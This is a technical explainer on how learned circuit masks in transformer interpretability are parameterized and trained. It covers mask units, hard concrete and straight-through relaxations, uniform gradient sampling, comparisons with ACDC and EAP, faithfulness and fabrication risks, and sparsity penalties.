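# How learned circuit masks are parameterized: weights, neurons, heads and edges

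## What is a learned circuit mask?

A learned circuit mask is a set of keep-or-remove switches over the parts of a trained neural network. Researchers train the switches by gradient descent, the same procedure used to train neural networks, while keeping the network's weights fixed. When training ends, the parts whose switches are on form a circuit, a small piece of the network that researchers propose as an explanation of how the network performs one task. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms that a person can follow. Most of the work is on transformers, the architecture of current language models.

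### Components, edges and circuits

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP, a feed-forward network that works on one token position at a time. The attention part has several heads, each of which copies information from some token positions to others.

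The residual stream connects these parts. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. The stream does no processing itself. Heads and MLPs read their input from it and add their output back to it. The heads in a layer run in parallel and add their results independently, so each head counts as a separate component, as each MLP does. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI with roughly 120 million parameters, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. It is tiny by present standards, but much of the circuit literature is based on it.

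Because the stream is a sum, one can take it apart again. Let $y_0$ be the token vector and $y_j$ the output of component $j$. In the notation of Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, component $i$ computes

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j<i} y_j\Big).$$

Each term inside the bracket is an edge, meaning the contribution of one component's output to the input of one later component. An experimenter can change what component 9 receives from component 3 without changing what any other component receives from component 3. The code that runs the model keeps only the total of these contributions, so edges are a more detailed description of the same computation. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. The number is that high partly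 because they give each head three separate inputs: a query and a key, which determine where the head attends, and a value, which determines what it copies.

A circuit is a subset of these components and edges, and it is always a circuit for some task. Tasks are loosely defined. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) note in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a task is a human idea, such as "addition", that researchers specify only through a dataset of example prompts.

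### The indirect-object task

The most common example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. GPT-2 Small is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". To get this right, it is enough to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model scored the right name higher than the other 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference, which is the right name's raw score minus the other's before the scores are turned into probabilities, was 3.56.

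They then traced the behaviour by hand to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output. To test the circuit, they left the MLPs in place and replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the answer. The circuit alone reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. Later methods use this task because they can compare their results with a human-found circuit, although that circuit is not a certain ground truth.

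### The mask and its objective

Suppose a network has $n$ units, where a unit is whatever one switch controls. The mask is a list $m = (m_1, \dots, m_n)$ in which 1 keeps a unit and 0 removes it. If a unit normally contributes $a_i$ and its replacement value is $r_i$, the masked network uses

$$m_i\,a_i + (1 - m_i)\,r_i .$$

The weights never change. Write $f_m(x)$ for the output of the masked network on a prompt $x$, and $t(x)$ for the output it ought to have. Nearly every method then solves some version of

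$$\min_m \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D\big(t(x),\, f_m(x)\big)\big] \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i .$$

The first term is the mismatch with the target, averaged over the task's prompts. The second is an L0 penalty, which adds $\lambda$ for each unit kept. Without the penalty, a mask that keeps every unit would be optimal whenever the target is the full network's own output. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, use this form and penalise the expected share of units kept. Bhaskar and colleagues instead minimise the mismatch under the constraint that sparsity, the share of units removed, is at least some value $c$.

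For language models, $D$ is usually the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and large when the second assigns low probability to outcomes that are likely under the first.

With 32,000 edges there are $2^{32{,}000}$ possible masks, so nobody can try them all. Five decisions turn the formula into a procedure that runs.

1. The unit: a switch can sit on a single weight, a neuron, an attention head, a whole block or an edge.
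2. The relaxation: a hard 0 or 1 gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so training needs a differentiable stand-in, and the common ones are hard concrete variables and straight-through estimators.
3. The control of size: the researcher either fixes the price $\lambda$ and accepts whatever size results, or sets a target sparsity and lets the price adjust.
4. The replacement value: a removed unit can contribute zero, an average, or its activation on a corrupted example, which is a minimally changed input with a different correct answer.
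5. The target: the loss can compare the masked network with the full network's output probabilities, with the full network's top answer, or with the correct labels.

The training target determines what the mask explains. Cao and colleagues train against correct labels (together with a small classifier on top), so their loss rewards a mask for being right even where the full network would be wrong. Bhaskar and colleagues train against the full network's probabilities. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, object that this approach, which uses KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, penalises a circuit for differences unrelated to the task. They train on the full network's top answer instead, but this has a drawback too. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 Small gives the right name a probability of only 49% on average. A loss based only on the top answer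 keeps pushing the masked network towards 100%, while a KL loss holds it near 49%. For explaining what the network does, the KL target seems safer, at least on this task.

Mask training came from pruning, the practice of deleting parts of a network to make it smaller or faster. Circuit researchers use the same optimisation to isolate one behaviour rather than to save computation.

### Two methods that train no mask

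Papers on learned masks usually compare them with two other ways of choosing edges. The first is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from Conmy and colleagues, which removes edges greedily. It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. For each edge into a component, it replaces the edge's activation with the one from a corrupted prompt and measures the KL divergence from the full model. It removes the edge permanently only if the divergence rises by less than a threshold $\tau$. A higher $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit.

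On a task where GPT-2 Small must continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found. ACDC is slow because it tests each edge separately. Each decision to keep or remove an edge is final and depends on which edges remain at that moment. In one ACDC experiment, the order of the tests affected the result.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all those tests with one estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, approximate the effect of corrupting an edge by a first-order Taylor expansion:

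$$L(\text{edge corrupted}) - L(\text{clean}) \;\approx\; (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}} .$$

Here $L$ is a task score such as the logit difference, and $e$ is the activation on the edge. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores for all edges. The method averages the absolute scores over prompts and keeps the top $k$ edges. KL divergence from the full model cannot serve as $L$ because it is at its minimum before any edge is changed, so all its gradients are zero.

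The approximation is poor. On a small model that completes Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with the true effects of corrupting each edge and found $R^2 = 0.27$, with the estimates about double the true effects. EAP still matched the human-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. This may be because a rough ranking of edges is enough, or because overlap with a human-found circuit is a noisy score, which Syed and colleagues list as a limitation.

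EAP scores each edge with the rest of the network intact, and ACDC tests edges one by one. Mask training's main advantage over both is that it adjusts all the switches together, so it can find sets of units that work only in combination. The concern is that this search can also find a combination that the full network never uses.

### Faithfulness, the complement and fabrication

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's output matches that of the full network on the task. Papers measure it differently. Wang and colleagues take the gap between the two average logit differences, which was 0.46 for their circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues report KL divergence. Rai and colleagues rescale a task score $s$, so that 0 means no better than a network with everything removed and 1 means a match with the full network:

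$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{s(\text{circuit}) - s(\text{nothing kept})}{s(\text{full network}) - s(\text{nothing kept})} .$$

This ratio can exceed 1, because a circuit sometimes does the task better than the network it came from. A score above 1 should concern the reader, because it means the removed parts affected the network's performance on the task and the circuit leaves that effect out.

The complement is everything outside the circuit, obtained by replacing every $m_i$ with $1 - m_i$. *Query Circuits* (2025) tests both the circuit and its complement. A faithful circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, and a complement that fails at the task indicates that the circuit was necessary.

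Neither test directly measures what the full network computes, so both can miss fabrication, in which the masked network performs the task by a computation that the unmasked network does not carry out. Suppose component A writes the right answer into the residual stream and component B writes its exact opposite. The two cancel, so component C, which could turn A's signal into an output, receives nothing. The full network solves the task through component D instead. If a mask removes B and D, C receives A's signal and produces the right answer. The circuit of A and C is small and perfectly faithful, but it contributes nothing to the full network's output.

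Removing parts of a real network can change what the remaining parts do. Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once and expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over the copying. They then examined what the eight heads with the strongest effect had been doing before the removal. Four had already behaved much like name movers, but one had mostly attended to the repeated name and copied it, which gives the wrong answer. A mask that dropped the name movers and kept their substitutes might well score as faithful, even though it would describe how the network works after the name movers are removed.

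Two results give more direct evidence that masks can create abilities. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a mask over the weights of a frozen image classifier taught it new tasks, and *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that networks with random weights contain subnetworks that perform well. So the success of a masked network does not by itself show what the full network does. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit found by their own method can be perfectly faithful and still misrepresent the full model's computation. This matters because people want to use circuits to predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, or to repair it, and a circuit created by the mask describes a different computation from the one the model performs.

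Even without fabrication, a faithful circuit can mislead by merging separate mechanisms or omitting one. When Rai and colleagues ran circuit discovery on an even mixture of addition problems and a task about which object is in which box, they got one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on the first and 0.70 on the second. Circuits found from either task alone failed on the other. The mixed circuit combined two mechanisms, but nearly all its edges also appeared in at least one of the single-task circuits, so there is little sign of fabrication. Omission can occur when a network runs two redundant mechanisms in parallel. Either is faithful alone, so a mask penalized for size will tend to keep only one.

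It is hard to distinguish incompleteness from fabrication using only faithfulness and the complement. The task survives removal of the circuit both in the redundant network, where the second mechanism remains, and in the made-up case with A, B, C and D, where D remains.

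## How can a keep-or-remove decision be trained by gradient descent?

Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if a parameter moved slightly, then takes a small step in the direction that lowers it. This fails for a keep-or-remove switch. Suppose unit $i$ has a real-valued parameter $\ell_i$ and its switch is a step function: $m_i = 1$ when $\ell_i > 0$, and $m_i = 0$ otherwise. Moving $\ell_i$ from 0.30 to 0.31 changes neither the mask nor the loss. The slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist, so gradient descent has no direction in which to move $\ell_i$. Trying every mask instead is infeasible because the number of masks doubles with each added unit.

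The simplest approach is to let each switch take any value from 0 to 1 and train that value directly. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, warn that such switches tend to settle at whatever intermediate value suits the loss and never reach 0 or 1. A worse problem for circuits is that continuous masks can rescale the weights and so change the function that the network computes. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, ruled them out for this reason when looking for the weights of a frozen network that perform a given subtask. With thousands of switches at intermediate values, training can rebalance the whole network, which leaves much more room to build a circuit that the original network didn't contain than keeping and removing units does.

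### Training probabilities

It is better to train the probability of keeping each unit. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) did this for ordinary pruning in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, training the weights along with the switches.

Let $\theta_i$ be the probability that the mask keeps unit $i$, and let $L(m)$ be the loss under a particular mask. Training now minimises the average loss over random masks. If the other switches stay put, that average is

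$$\theta_i\,L(m_i{=}1) + (1-\theta_i)\,L(m_i{=}0),$$

a straight line in $\theta_i$. So the gradient exists, and averaging over the other switches gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_i} = \mathbb{E}\big[L(m_i{=}1) - L(m_i{=}0)\big].$$

This is the change in loss when unit $i$ goes from removed to kept, averaged over random states of everything else. It is better than the score EAP estimates in the intact network, because it reflects the unit's effect in many different partial circuits.

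Unfortunately it is expensive. Computing the difference exactly for each edge of GPT-2 Small would take more than 32,000 forward passes for a single random mask. A cheaper estimator, which reinforcement learning researchers call REINFORCE, runs the network once per random mask and multiplies the whole loss by a factor for each switch:

$$\Big(\frac{m_i}{\theta_i} - \frac{1-m_i}{1-\theta_i}\Big)\,L(m).$$

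This estimate equals the true gradient on average, but it is very noisy because every switch receives the same loss value, which depends on thousands of other switches. Li and Janson tried an importance-sampling estimator that reduces to the same formula, and its estimates were poor. Most of the variation came from which other edges were present, and little of it from the edge under study. Louizos and colleagues avoid REINFORCE for the same reason, and note that the usual ways to reduce the noise need auxiliary models or extra evaluations of the network.

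The practical methods replace the difference $L(m_i{=}1) - L(m_i{=}0)$ with a derivative, because one backward pass computes the derivatives for all switches at once. These methods differ in large part by the value of $m_i$, between 0 and 1, at which they take that derivative.

### The hard concrete variable

Louizos and colleagues construct a random switch whose value is often exactly 0 or exactly 1, and which has a usable gradient when its value is in between. Each training step draws a new value for every switch in four operations.

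1. Draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and turn it into noise, $\eta = \log u - \log(1-u)$. This noise has a bell-shaped distribution (the logistic distribution) centred on zero.
2. Add the learned parameter $\ell$, called the location, divide by a temperature $\beta$, and apply the sigmoid $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$:

$$s = \sigma\Big(\frac{\eta + \ell}{\beta}\Big).$$

3. Stretch the result from the interval $(0, 1)$ to a slightly wider interval $(\gamma, \zeta)$, usually from $-0.1$ to $1.1$:

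$$\bar{s} = s\,(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma = 1.2\,s - 0.1.$$

4. Clamp anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1:

$$m = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s})).$$

With $\ell = 0$ and $\beta = 2/3$, a draw of $u = 0.3$ gives $\eta = -0.85$, $s = 0.22$, and a switch value of 0.16. A draw of $u = 0.1$ gives $s = 0.036$. Stretching changes this to $-0.06$, and clamping then sets it to exactly 0.

The reparameterization trick puts all the randomness in $u$, which has no trainable parameters. Once $u$ is fixed, the switch is a deterministic function of $\ell$, and backpropagation can differentiate through it.

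Stopping after the second step would leave a plain concrete variable, which never reaches 0. Louizos and colleagues object to this because a network can skip a computation only if its switch is exactly 0. In circuit research, a plain concrete mask would also let every "removed" unit pass a little of its signal into the network throughout training.

The temperature $\beta$ controls how close the draws tend to be to 0 or 1. When $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, the sigmoid values cluster near 0 and 1. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the variable becomes binary and the usable gradient disappears.

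### The expected L0 penalty

With random switches, the L0 penalty charges for the expected number of units kept. For hard concrete switches this number has an exact formula, which follows from two facts. First, the noise satisfies $P(\eta \le x) = \sigma(x)$, since $\eta \le x$ exactly when $u \le \sigma(x)$. Second, the switch is above 0 when $\bar{s} > 0$, meaning

$$s > \frac{-\gamma}{\zeta-\gamma} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{\eta + \ell}{\beta} > \log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}.$$

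Putting them together,

$$P(m > 0) = P\Big(\eta > \beta \log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta} - \ell\Big) = \sigma\Big(\ell - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\Big).$$

The expected L0 penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of these probabilities over all units. It can be computed without sampling, so it adds no noise to the gradient. Cao and colleagues use the same expression and draw one set of noise values per training step to estimate the rest of the loss.

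With the usual stretch, $-\gamma/\zeta = 1/11$, whose logarithm is about $-2.40$, so at temperature $2/3$ the probability of a non-zero switch is $\sigma(\ell + 1.60)$. For a location of 0 this is 0.832, so about 17% of draws are exactly 0. By symmetry another 17% are exactly 1, and in the remaining 66% the forward pass uses a fractional switch. Lowering the temperature to $\beta = 0.5$ raises the share of draws that are exactly 0 or 1 from about 34% to about 46%.

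The L0 penalty is deliberately the same for a switch at 0.05 as for a switch at 1. At location 0, the average value of the switch is 0.5, but the penalty is 0.83 of a unit. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the switch's value, would pull every retained switch below 1, whereas L0 penalises a switch only for being open at all, whatever its value.

When the clamp sets a draw to exactly 0 or 1, the draw passes back no gradient from the task loss. This happens to a third of draws at location 0. At location 3, about 80% of draws are exactly 1 and 1% are exactly 0, which leaves 19% with a gradient. The penalty's gradient is also weaker there, at about a fourteenth of its strength at location 0. A switch that has moved well into the open position therefore changes slowly, whether the evidence now favors opening or closing it.

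Louizos and colleagues acknowledge that the clamp makes the gradient sparse, but they do not expect this to hurt training, because networks of rectified linear units have sparse gradients too and train well. They also show that the noise smooths the clamp on average, so a switch that has moved past either end can still get a gradient and return whenever a random draw falls on the clamp's slope.

After training, they drop the noise and the temperature, and stretch and clamp $\sigma(\ell)$ directly. Switches with locations $\ell$ between about $-2.4$ and $2.4$ still have fractional values, which must be rounded to get a circuit.

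### The temperature in Edge Pruning

Edge Pruning uses hard concrete switches on edges, but Bhaskar and colleagues print a different formula:

$$s = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\eta + \ell\Big), \qquad \text{with "temperature" } \frac{1}{\beta} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Here the temperature acts only on the noise, whereas in the original it divides both the noise and the location. Cao and colleagues and *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) both give the original form. Bhaskar and colleagues base their version on CoFi Pruning, a method for compressing models.

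Leaving the location undivided is harmless because it only rescales the learned parameter, which has much the same effect as changing the learning rate. The factor multiplying the noise matters more. If $\beta = 2/3$ and the paper has only labelled the wrong quantity, the noise is multiplied by 1.5 and a switch at location 0 behaves exactly as in the worked example. Taken literally, the printed line multiplies the noise by $2/3$. That corresponds to a temperature of 1.5 in the original formula, well above the range in which draws gather at 0 and 1. At location 0, only 2.7% of draws would then be exactly 0 and 2.7% exactly 1, leaving almost 95% fractional.

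Under the literal reading, most edges would carry a mixture of clean and corrupted activations for much of Edge Pruning's training. It is unclear from the printed equations which version produced the results. Anyone reproducing the method should take the sampling line from the code Bhaskar and colleagues released, then check that the sparsity term uses the matching probability.

### Gumbel-sigmoid masks and the straight-through estimator

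Csordás and colleagues use switches that are exactly 0 or 1 in the forward pass. They begin with the Gumbel-softmax, a differentiable way to choose randomly among several options. It adds independent noise from the Gumbel distribution to each option's score, divides the results by a temperature $\tau$, and applies a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1.

A switch has two options. Give "keep" the score $\ell$ and "remove" the score 0. The softmax value for "keep" then simplifies to a sigmoid:

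$$s = \frac{e^{(\ell+g_1)/\tau}}{e^{(\ell+g_1)/\tau} + e^{g_2/\tau}} = \sigma\Big(\frac{\ell + g_1 - g_2}{\tau}\Big).$$

A Gumbel draw is $g = -\log(-\log U)$ for a uniform $U$, so

$$s = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\ell - \log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}\Big)\Big).$$

The difference between two Gumbel draws follows the logistic distribution. This $s$ is therefore the same random variable as in the second step of hard concrete, and the two methods part ways only in what they do with it. Where hard concrete stretches and clamps, Csordás and colleagues round:

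$$m = \big[\mathbb{1}_{s>0.5} - s\big]_{\text{stop}} + s.$$

This switch uses the straight-through estimator. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{s>0.5}$ is 1 when $s$ exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Backpropagation treats the bracket marked "stop" as a constant. In the forward pass, the two copies of $s$ cancel, so the network runs with a hard 0 or 1. In the backward pass, only the final $s$ has a derivative, so the switch passes back the sigmoid's gradient.

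The chance of keeping a unit does not depend on the temperature. The switch is 1 when $s > 0.5$, which happens when the quantity inside the sigmoid is positive, and dividing by a positive $\tau$ cannot change its sign. Hence

$$P(m=1) = P\Big(\ell > \log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}\Big) = P\big(U_1 > U_2^{\,e^{\ell}}\big) = \int_0^1 \big(1 - u^{e^{\ell}}\big)\,du = 1 - \frac{1}{e^{\ell}+1} = \sigma(\ell).$$

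So $\ell$ is a logit, the log-odds of keeping the unit. Csordás and colleagues start every weight at a keep probability of 0.9 and, after training, keep the weights whose probability exceeds 0.5. Their penalty is proportional to the sum of the logits, so it pushes each logit down with a constant gradient. The gradient of the expected L0 penalty, by contrast, shrinks toward zero for weights that are almost certain to be kept or removed.

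They conclude from the temperature result that $\tau$ can be chosen freely, because it only scales the logit's gradient by $1/\tau$ and their optimiser, Adam, largely normalises such scaling away. They set $\tau = 1$ throughout. This argument is incomplete because the backward pass multiplies the loss gradient by $s(1-s)/\tau$, and $s$ itself depends on $\tau$. At $\tau = 1$, a draw in which logit plus noise equals 2 receives about 42% of the weight of a draw at the threshold, but at $\tau = 0.1$ it receives almost none. A low temperature therefore concentrates the gradient on the few draws close to the threshold.

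To see how temperature affects the gradient, suppose the loss is proportional to the switch, with slope 1, and the logit is 0. The true gradient with respect to the logit is then $1/4$. At $\tau = 1$, the straight-through gradient has the right sign but averages $1/6$, a third too small, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 between draws. At $\tau = 0.1$, the average is 0.248, close to the true value, but the standard deviation is about 0.6. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces bias but increases noise, even though it doesn't change the keep probability.

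A second bias remains at any temperature. The forward pass uses only $m = 0$ or $m = 1$, so backpropagation takes the loss derivative at one of those values, while the true gradient depends on the difference in loss between them. The two agree if the loss is linear in $m$, but in a neural network it generally isn't. Suppose the loss is $\sigma(20(m-0.5))$, which is nearly flat except for a steep rise around $m = 0.5$. Changing $m$ from 0 to 1 raises the loss by almost exactly 1, but the derivative at either end is about 0.0009, so the estimator sends back roughly a thousandth of the signal it should. Attention can behave this way because a softmax over token positions may flip from one position to another partway through the change.

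Louizos and colleagues say they avoid the straight-through estimator because of this kind of bias. Csordás and colleagues argue, in effect, that the errors cannot compound from layer to layer, because the mask acts directly on the network's parameters and any gradient path back to a logit therefore crosses at most one straight-through step. That seems right, though a single step can still give a misleading gradient for a unit whose effect is confined to the middle of its range.

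To reduce noise, they typically draw between 4 and 8 masks per batch and apply each to a different part of the batch. They also tested whether training produces repeatable masks. For each of 10 image classifiers, they picked 10 random pairs of classes and trained two masks per pair. The overlap between the two masks, measured as the number of weights in both divided by the number in either, averaged 93%, so sampling noise evidently had little influence on which weights were kept. The test cannot detect bias, because a systematic error would affect both masks in the same way.

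### Masks without noise

*Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification* (2019) removes the randomness to avoid training that gradient estimators make biased or noisy. It replaces the step function with a sigmoid that grows sharper during training:

$$m = \sigma(k\,\ell).$$

The sharpness $k$ starts at 1, which gives an ordinary sigmoid, and then increases. As $k$ grows, switches with negative $\ell$ approach 0 and those with positive $\ell$ approach 1. The original method trains the weights and switches together, but the same formula can be used with frozen weights.

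For any given $k$ the gradient is exact, apart from the noise of working with batches of examples, but it is the gradient of a problem in which every unit is partly present. It shrinks as $k$ rises and the problem approaches the actual keep-or-remove decision. For example, a switch with $\ell = 0.5$ has a value of 0.62 at $k = 1$ and a slope of 0.235 with respect to $\ell$. At $k = 10$ the value is 0.993 and the slope is 0.066. At $k = 100$ the slope is about $10^{-20}$, so the decision is final unless the optimiser still has momentum from earlier steps. The result depends on how fast $k$ rises relative to learning, because a fast schedule freezes decisions reached while all the neighbouring switches were still half open.

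With a deterministic mask, each training step also measures a unit's effect in only one partial network, whereas the probability formulation averages that effect over many states of the other units. As a result, a small early difference between two units that can substitute for each other may put them on opposite sides of the threshold.

The other noise-free option uses the step function in the forward pass and substitutes a smooth derivative in the backward pass. This surrogate might be the derivative of a sigmoid, or 1, as if the switch were equal to $\ell$. This method is the straight-through estimator without the random draw. OpenAI researchers use such masks on their weight-sparse models. Csordás and colleagues contrast their own random masks with earlier deterministic ones for networks that handle several tasks.

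With a step function, every switch is either fully on or fully off, so the loss during training measures the performance of a real circuit. The gradient is still biased because derivatives are taken only at those two values. Averaging doesn't reduce this bias, because a switch just below the threshold is off in every forward pass until accumulated gradients push it over. If the loss then rises, the switch may go straight back.

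### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson start from the difference in loss and ask which derivatives would reproduce it. For a single switch, with all others at 0 or 1, calculus gives the answer:

$$L(m_i{=}1) - L(m_i{=}0) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i}\,dm_i.$$

The right-hand side is the average slope over the whole interval, so the derivative at an $m_i$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is an unbiased estimate of the difference. This estimate is correct on average for the flat-steep-flat loss because some draws land on the steep part, and their large slopes make up for the small ones elsewhere.

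Doing this for one edge at a time would again take tens of thousands of passes. Uniform gradient sampling does it for a random subset of edges at once and sets the rest to 0 or 1. Each edge has a keep probability $\theta = \sigma(\ell)$ and a sampling frequency $w = \theta(1-\theta)$. In each forward pass,

$$m = \begin{cases} \text{a uniform draw from } (0,1) & \text{with probability } w,\\ 1 & \text{with probability } \theta - w/2,\\ 0 & \text{with probability } 1 - \theta - w/2. \end{cases}$$

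On average, the uniform draws replace equal numbers of 0s and 1s, so the mean value of the switch is still $\theta$. After each batch, the method averages the loss derivative over the passes in which the edge had a uniform draw, adds the gradient of the size penalty, and uses the sum to update $\ell$.

An undecided edge with $\theta = 0.5$ has a fractional mask value in 25% of passes, compared with 66% for hard concrete at location 0 and temperature $2/3$.

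A higher $w$ means more uniform draws for an edge, which makes that edge's gradient less noisy but disturbs the gradient estimates for all the other edges, because they are then computed with a partly present edge that would not occur in any circuit. Li and Janson show, under simplifying assumptions, that the best frequency is proportional to $\theta(1-\theta)$ times the spread of the edge's gradient. Including the spread brought no improvement in their tests, so they left it out.

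The method is unbiased only for one edge in isolation. When many edges are fractional at once, they interfere with each other. Li and Janson assume that this interference is small if the subset of fractional edges is small, but the subset is not obviously small at the start of training. They initialise every $\ell$ at 1, which gives $\theta = 0.73$ and $w = 0.197$, so a typical early pass has about 6,400 of the 32,491 edges in their graph of GPT-2 Small at fractional values. This number falls as training settles which edges to keep or remove.

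Noise is worst for edges that are nearly decided. Li and Janson generally use batches of 60 passes, with 5 inputs and 12 random masks for each. An undecided edge gets about 15 uniform draws per batch. An edge at $\theta = 0.99$ averages fewer than one, and in about 55% of batches it receives no gradient from the task loss.

Louizos and colleagues present hard concrete as a smooth version of L0 regularisation. Li and Janson instead think it works because it samples derivatives at partial switch values, which roughly approximates the integral above. On this view, the stretched and clamped sigmoid chooses sample points unevenly, and drawing them uniformly is the natural correction. This account fits the algebra well. It also suggests that hard concrete's fractional values, which look like a defect, are useful because they let the gradient capture effects that a purely binary mask misses.

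### How the relaxations compare

| Relaxation | Switch values in the forward pass during training | Where the task gradient vanishes | Noise from random masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concrete | Exact 0s and 1s, and many fractions | On every draw clamped to 0 or 1 | Yes |
| Gumbel-sigmoid, straight-through | Only 0 and 1 | On draws far from the threshold, more so at low temperature | Yes, and more at low temperature |
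| Continuous sparsification | Fractions that approach 0 and 1 | Away from the threshold, once the sigmoid is sharp | None |
| Step function with surrogate | Only 0 and 1 | Depends on the surrogate; nowhere if it is constant | None |
| Uniform gradient sampling | Mostly 0 and 1, some uniform fractions | On draws of exactly 0 or 1, which dominate once an edge is decided | Yes |

Of these, the values in the forward pass seem to matter most for fabrication. While switches are fractional, the loss can fall because the mask sets units to strengths that work well together. In the earlier example, components A and B cancel. Turning B down by 30% lets part of A's signal through, and if that signal happens to lower the loss, the gradient pushes B down further. Fabrication can still happen with hard switches, but they rule out solutions that depend on intermediate strengths.

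Li and Janson make the most direct comparison, training masks with hard concrete and uniform gradient sampling on the same GPT-2 Small edges. They tested both methods on the indirect-object task and the task of continuing a year with a later one, using four kinds of replacement value. In every case, uniform gradient sampling gave a lower KL divergence from the full model than hard concrete did at any given circuit size. They show this difference as curves and give numbers only for the comparison with ACDC. On the indirect-object task, with activations from altered prompts as replacements, uniform gradient sampling found a circuit of 385 edges with a divergence of 0.220. The smallest ACDC circuit with a similar divergence had about twice as many edges.

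To check whether their hard concrete baseline was weak, they also ran Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning implementation in that method's own evaluation settings. It did no better than their baseline. The comparison leaves out straight-through and deterministic masks, so it can't be used to rank them. A lower divergence at the same circuit size also does not rule out fabrication.

With uniform gradient sampling, the keep-or-remove decision ended up nearly certain for all but a few edges. With hard concrete, many parameters were still near zero after 10,000 batches, leaving their edges borderline, although including or excluding those edges generally made little difference to performance.

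*L0-ARM* trains exactly binary random switches with an unbiased gradient estimator. It reports pruning Wide-ResNets, a family of image classifiers, on two standard datasets where hard concrete failed to make the networks sparse. This result is evidence against hard concrete as an optimisation method, but it is weak evidence for circuits because it comes from ordinary pruning.

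## How is the circuit's size set, and what happens when the mask is rounded?

An extra term in the loss, not the relaxation, controls how many units the mask keeps. This term either adds a fixed penalty for each unit kept or pushes the mask toward a target sparsity.

### A fixed penalty

Cao and colleagues add a penalty to the loss equal to $\lambda$ times the expected share of units kept, so at $\lambda = 1$ keeping the whole network adds 1 to the loss. They hold $\lambda$ at 0 for the first quarter of training, raise it linearly to its maximum over the next half, and then keep it there. They say this schedule improves the search but don't explain why. A likely reason is that early gradients are a poor guide to which units matter, so a full-strength penalty would close useful switches along with useless ones, and a closed hard concrete switch gets little gradient to reopen.

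The maximum $\lambda$ was 1 in their main evaluation. To find the smallest subnetworks, they tried 1, 5, 25 and 125 and took the largest value that kept accuracy within 10% of fine-tuning, which trains all the network's weights on the task. The subnetwork's size results from this $\lambda$ and isn't set directly.

Csordás and colleagues penalize the sum of the logits, $\alpha \sum_i \ell_i$, rather than a count of weights. Lowering a logit from 0 to $-2$ reduces the penalty by $2\alpha$ and cuts the keep probability from 50% to 12%. Lowering it from $-6$ to $-8$ reduces the penalty by the same amount, although the weight was already almost certain to be removed.

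The penalty still sets how much a weight must reduce the loss to be kept. If removing a weight raises the loss by $\Delta$ on average, the gradient of the task loss pushes the weight's logit up with force $\Delta\,\theta(1-\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the keep probability. This force is at most $\Delta/4$, while the penalty pushes the logit down with constant force $\alpha$. With exact gradients, a weight can therefore stay in the circuit only if $\Delta > 4\alpha$.

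To choose $\alpha$, they train a mask on the network's full original task and raise $\alpha$ until performance starts to drop. They then lower it slightly, until the masked network recovers, for example, 95% of the original performance. If $\alpha$ is too low, the mask keeps weights that the task does not need, and two subtasks can seem to share more of the network than they do. If it is too high, the mask removes weights that the task needs. The chosen value transferred well between networks of different sizes. Calibrating on the full task seems sensible, because the researcher knows that the trained network can perform it.

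A more basic problem with fixed penalties is that they give poor control over size. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier with hard concrete switches under many values of $\lambda$. The network kept more than 80% of its switches open across several orders of magnitude of $\lambda$, and then the share dropped abruptly below 40%. They also point out that when the loss is not convex, there may be sizes that no value of $\lambda$ can produce.

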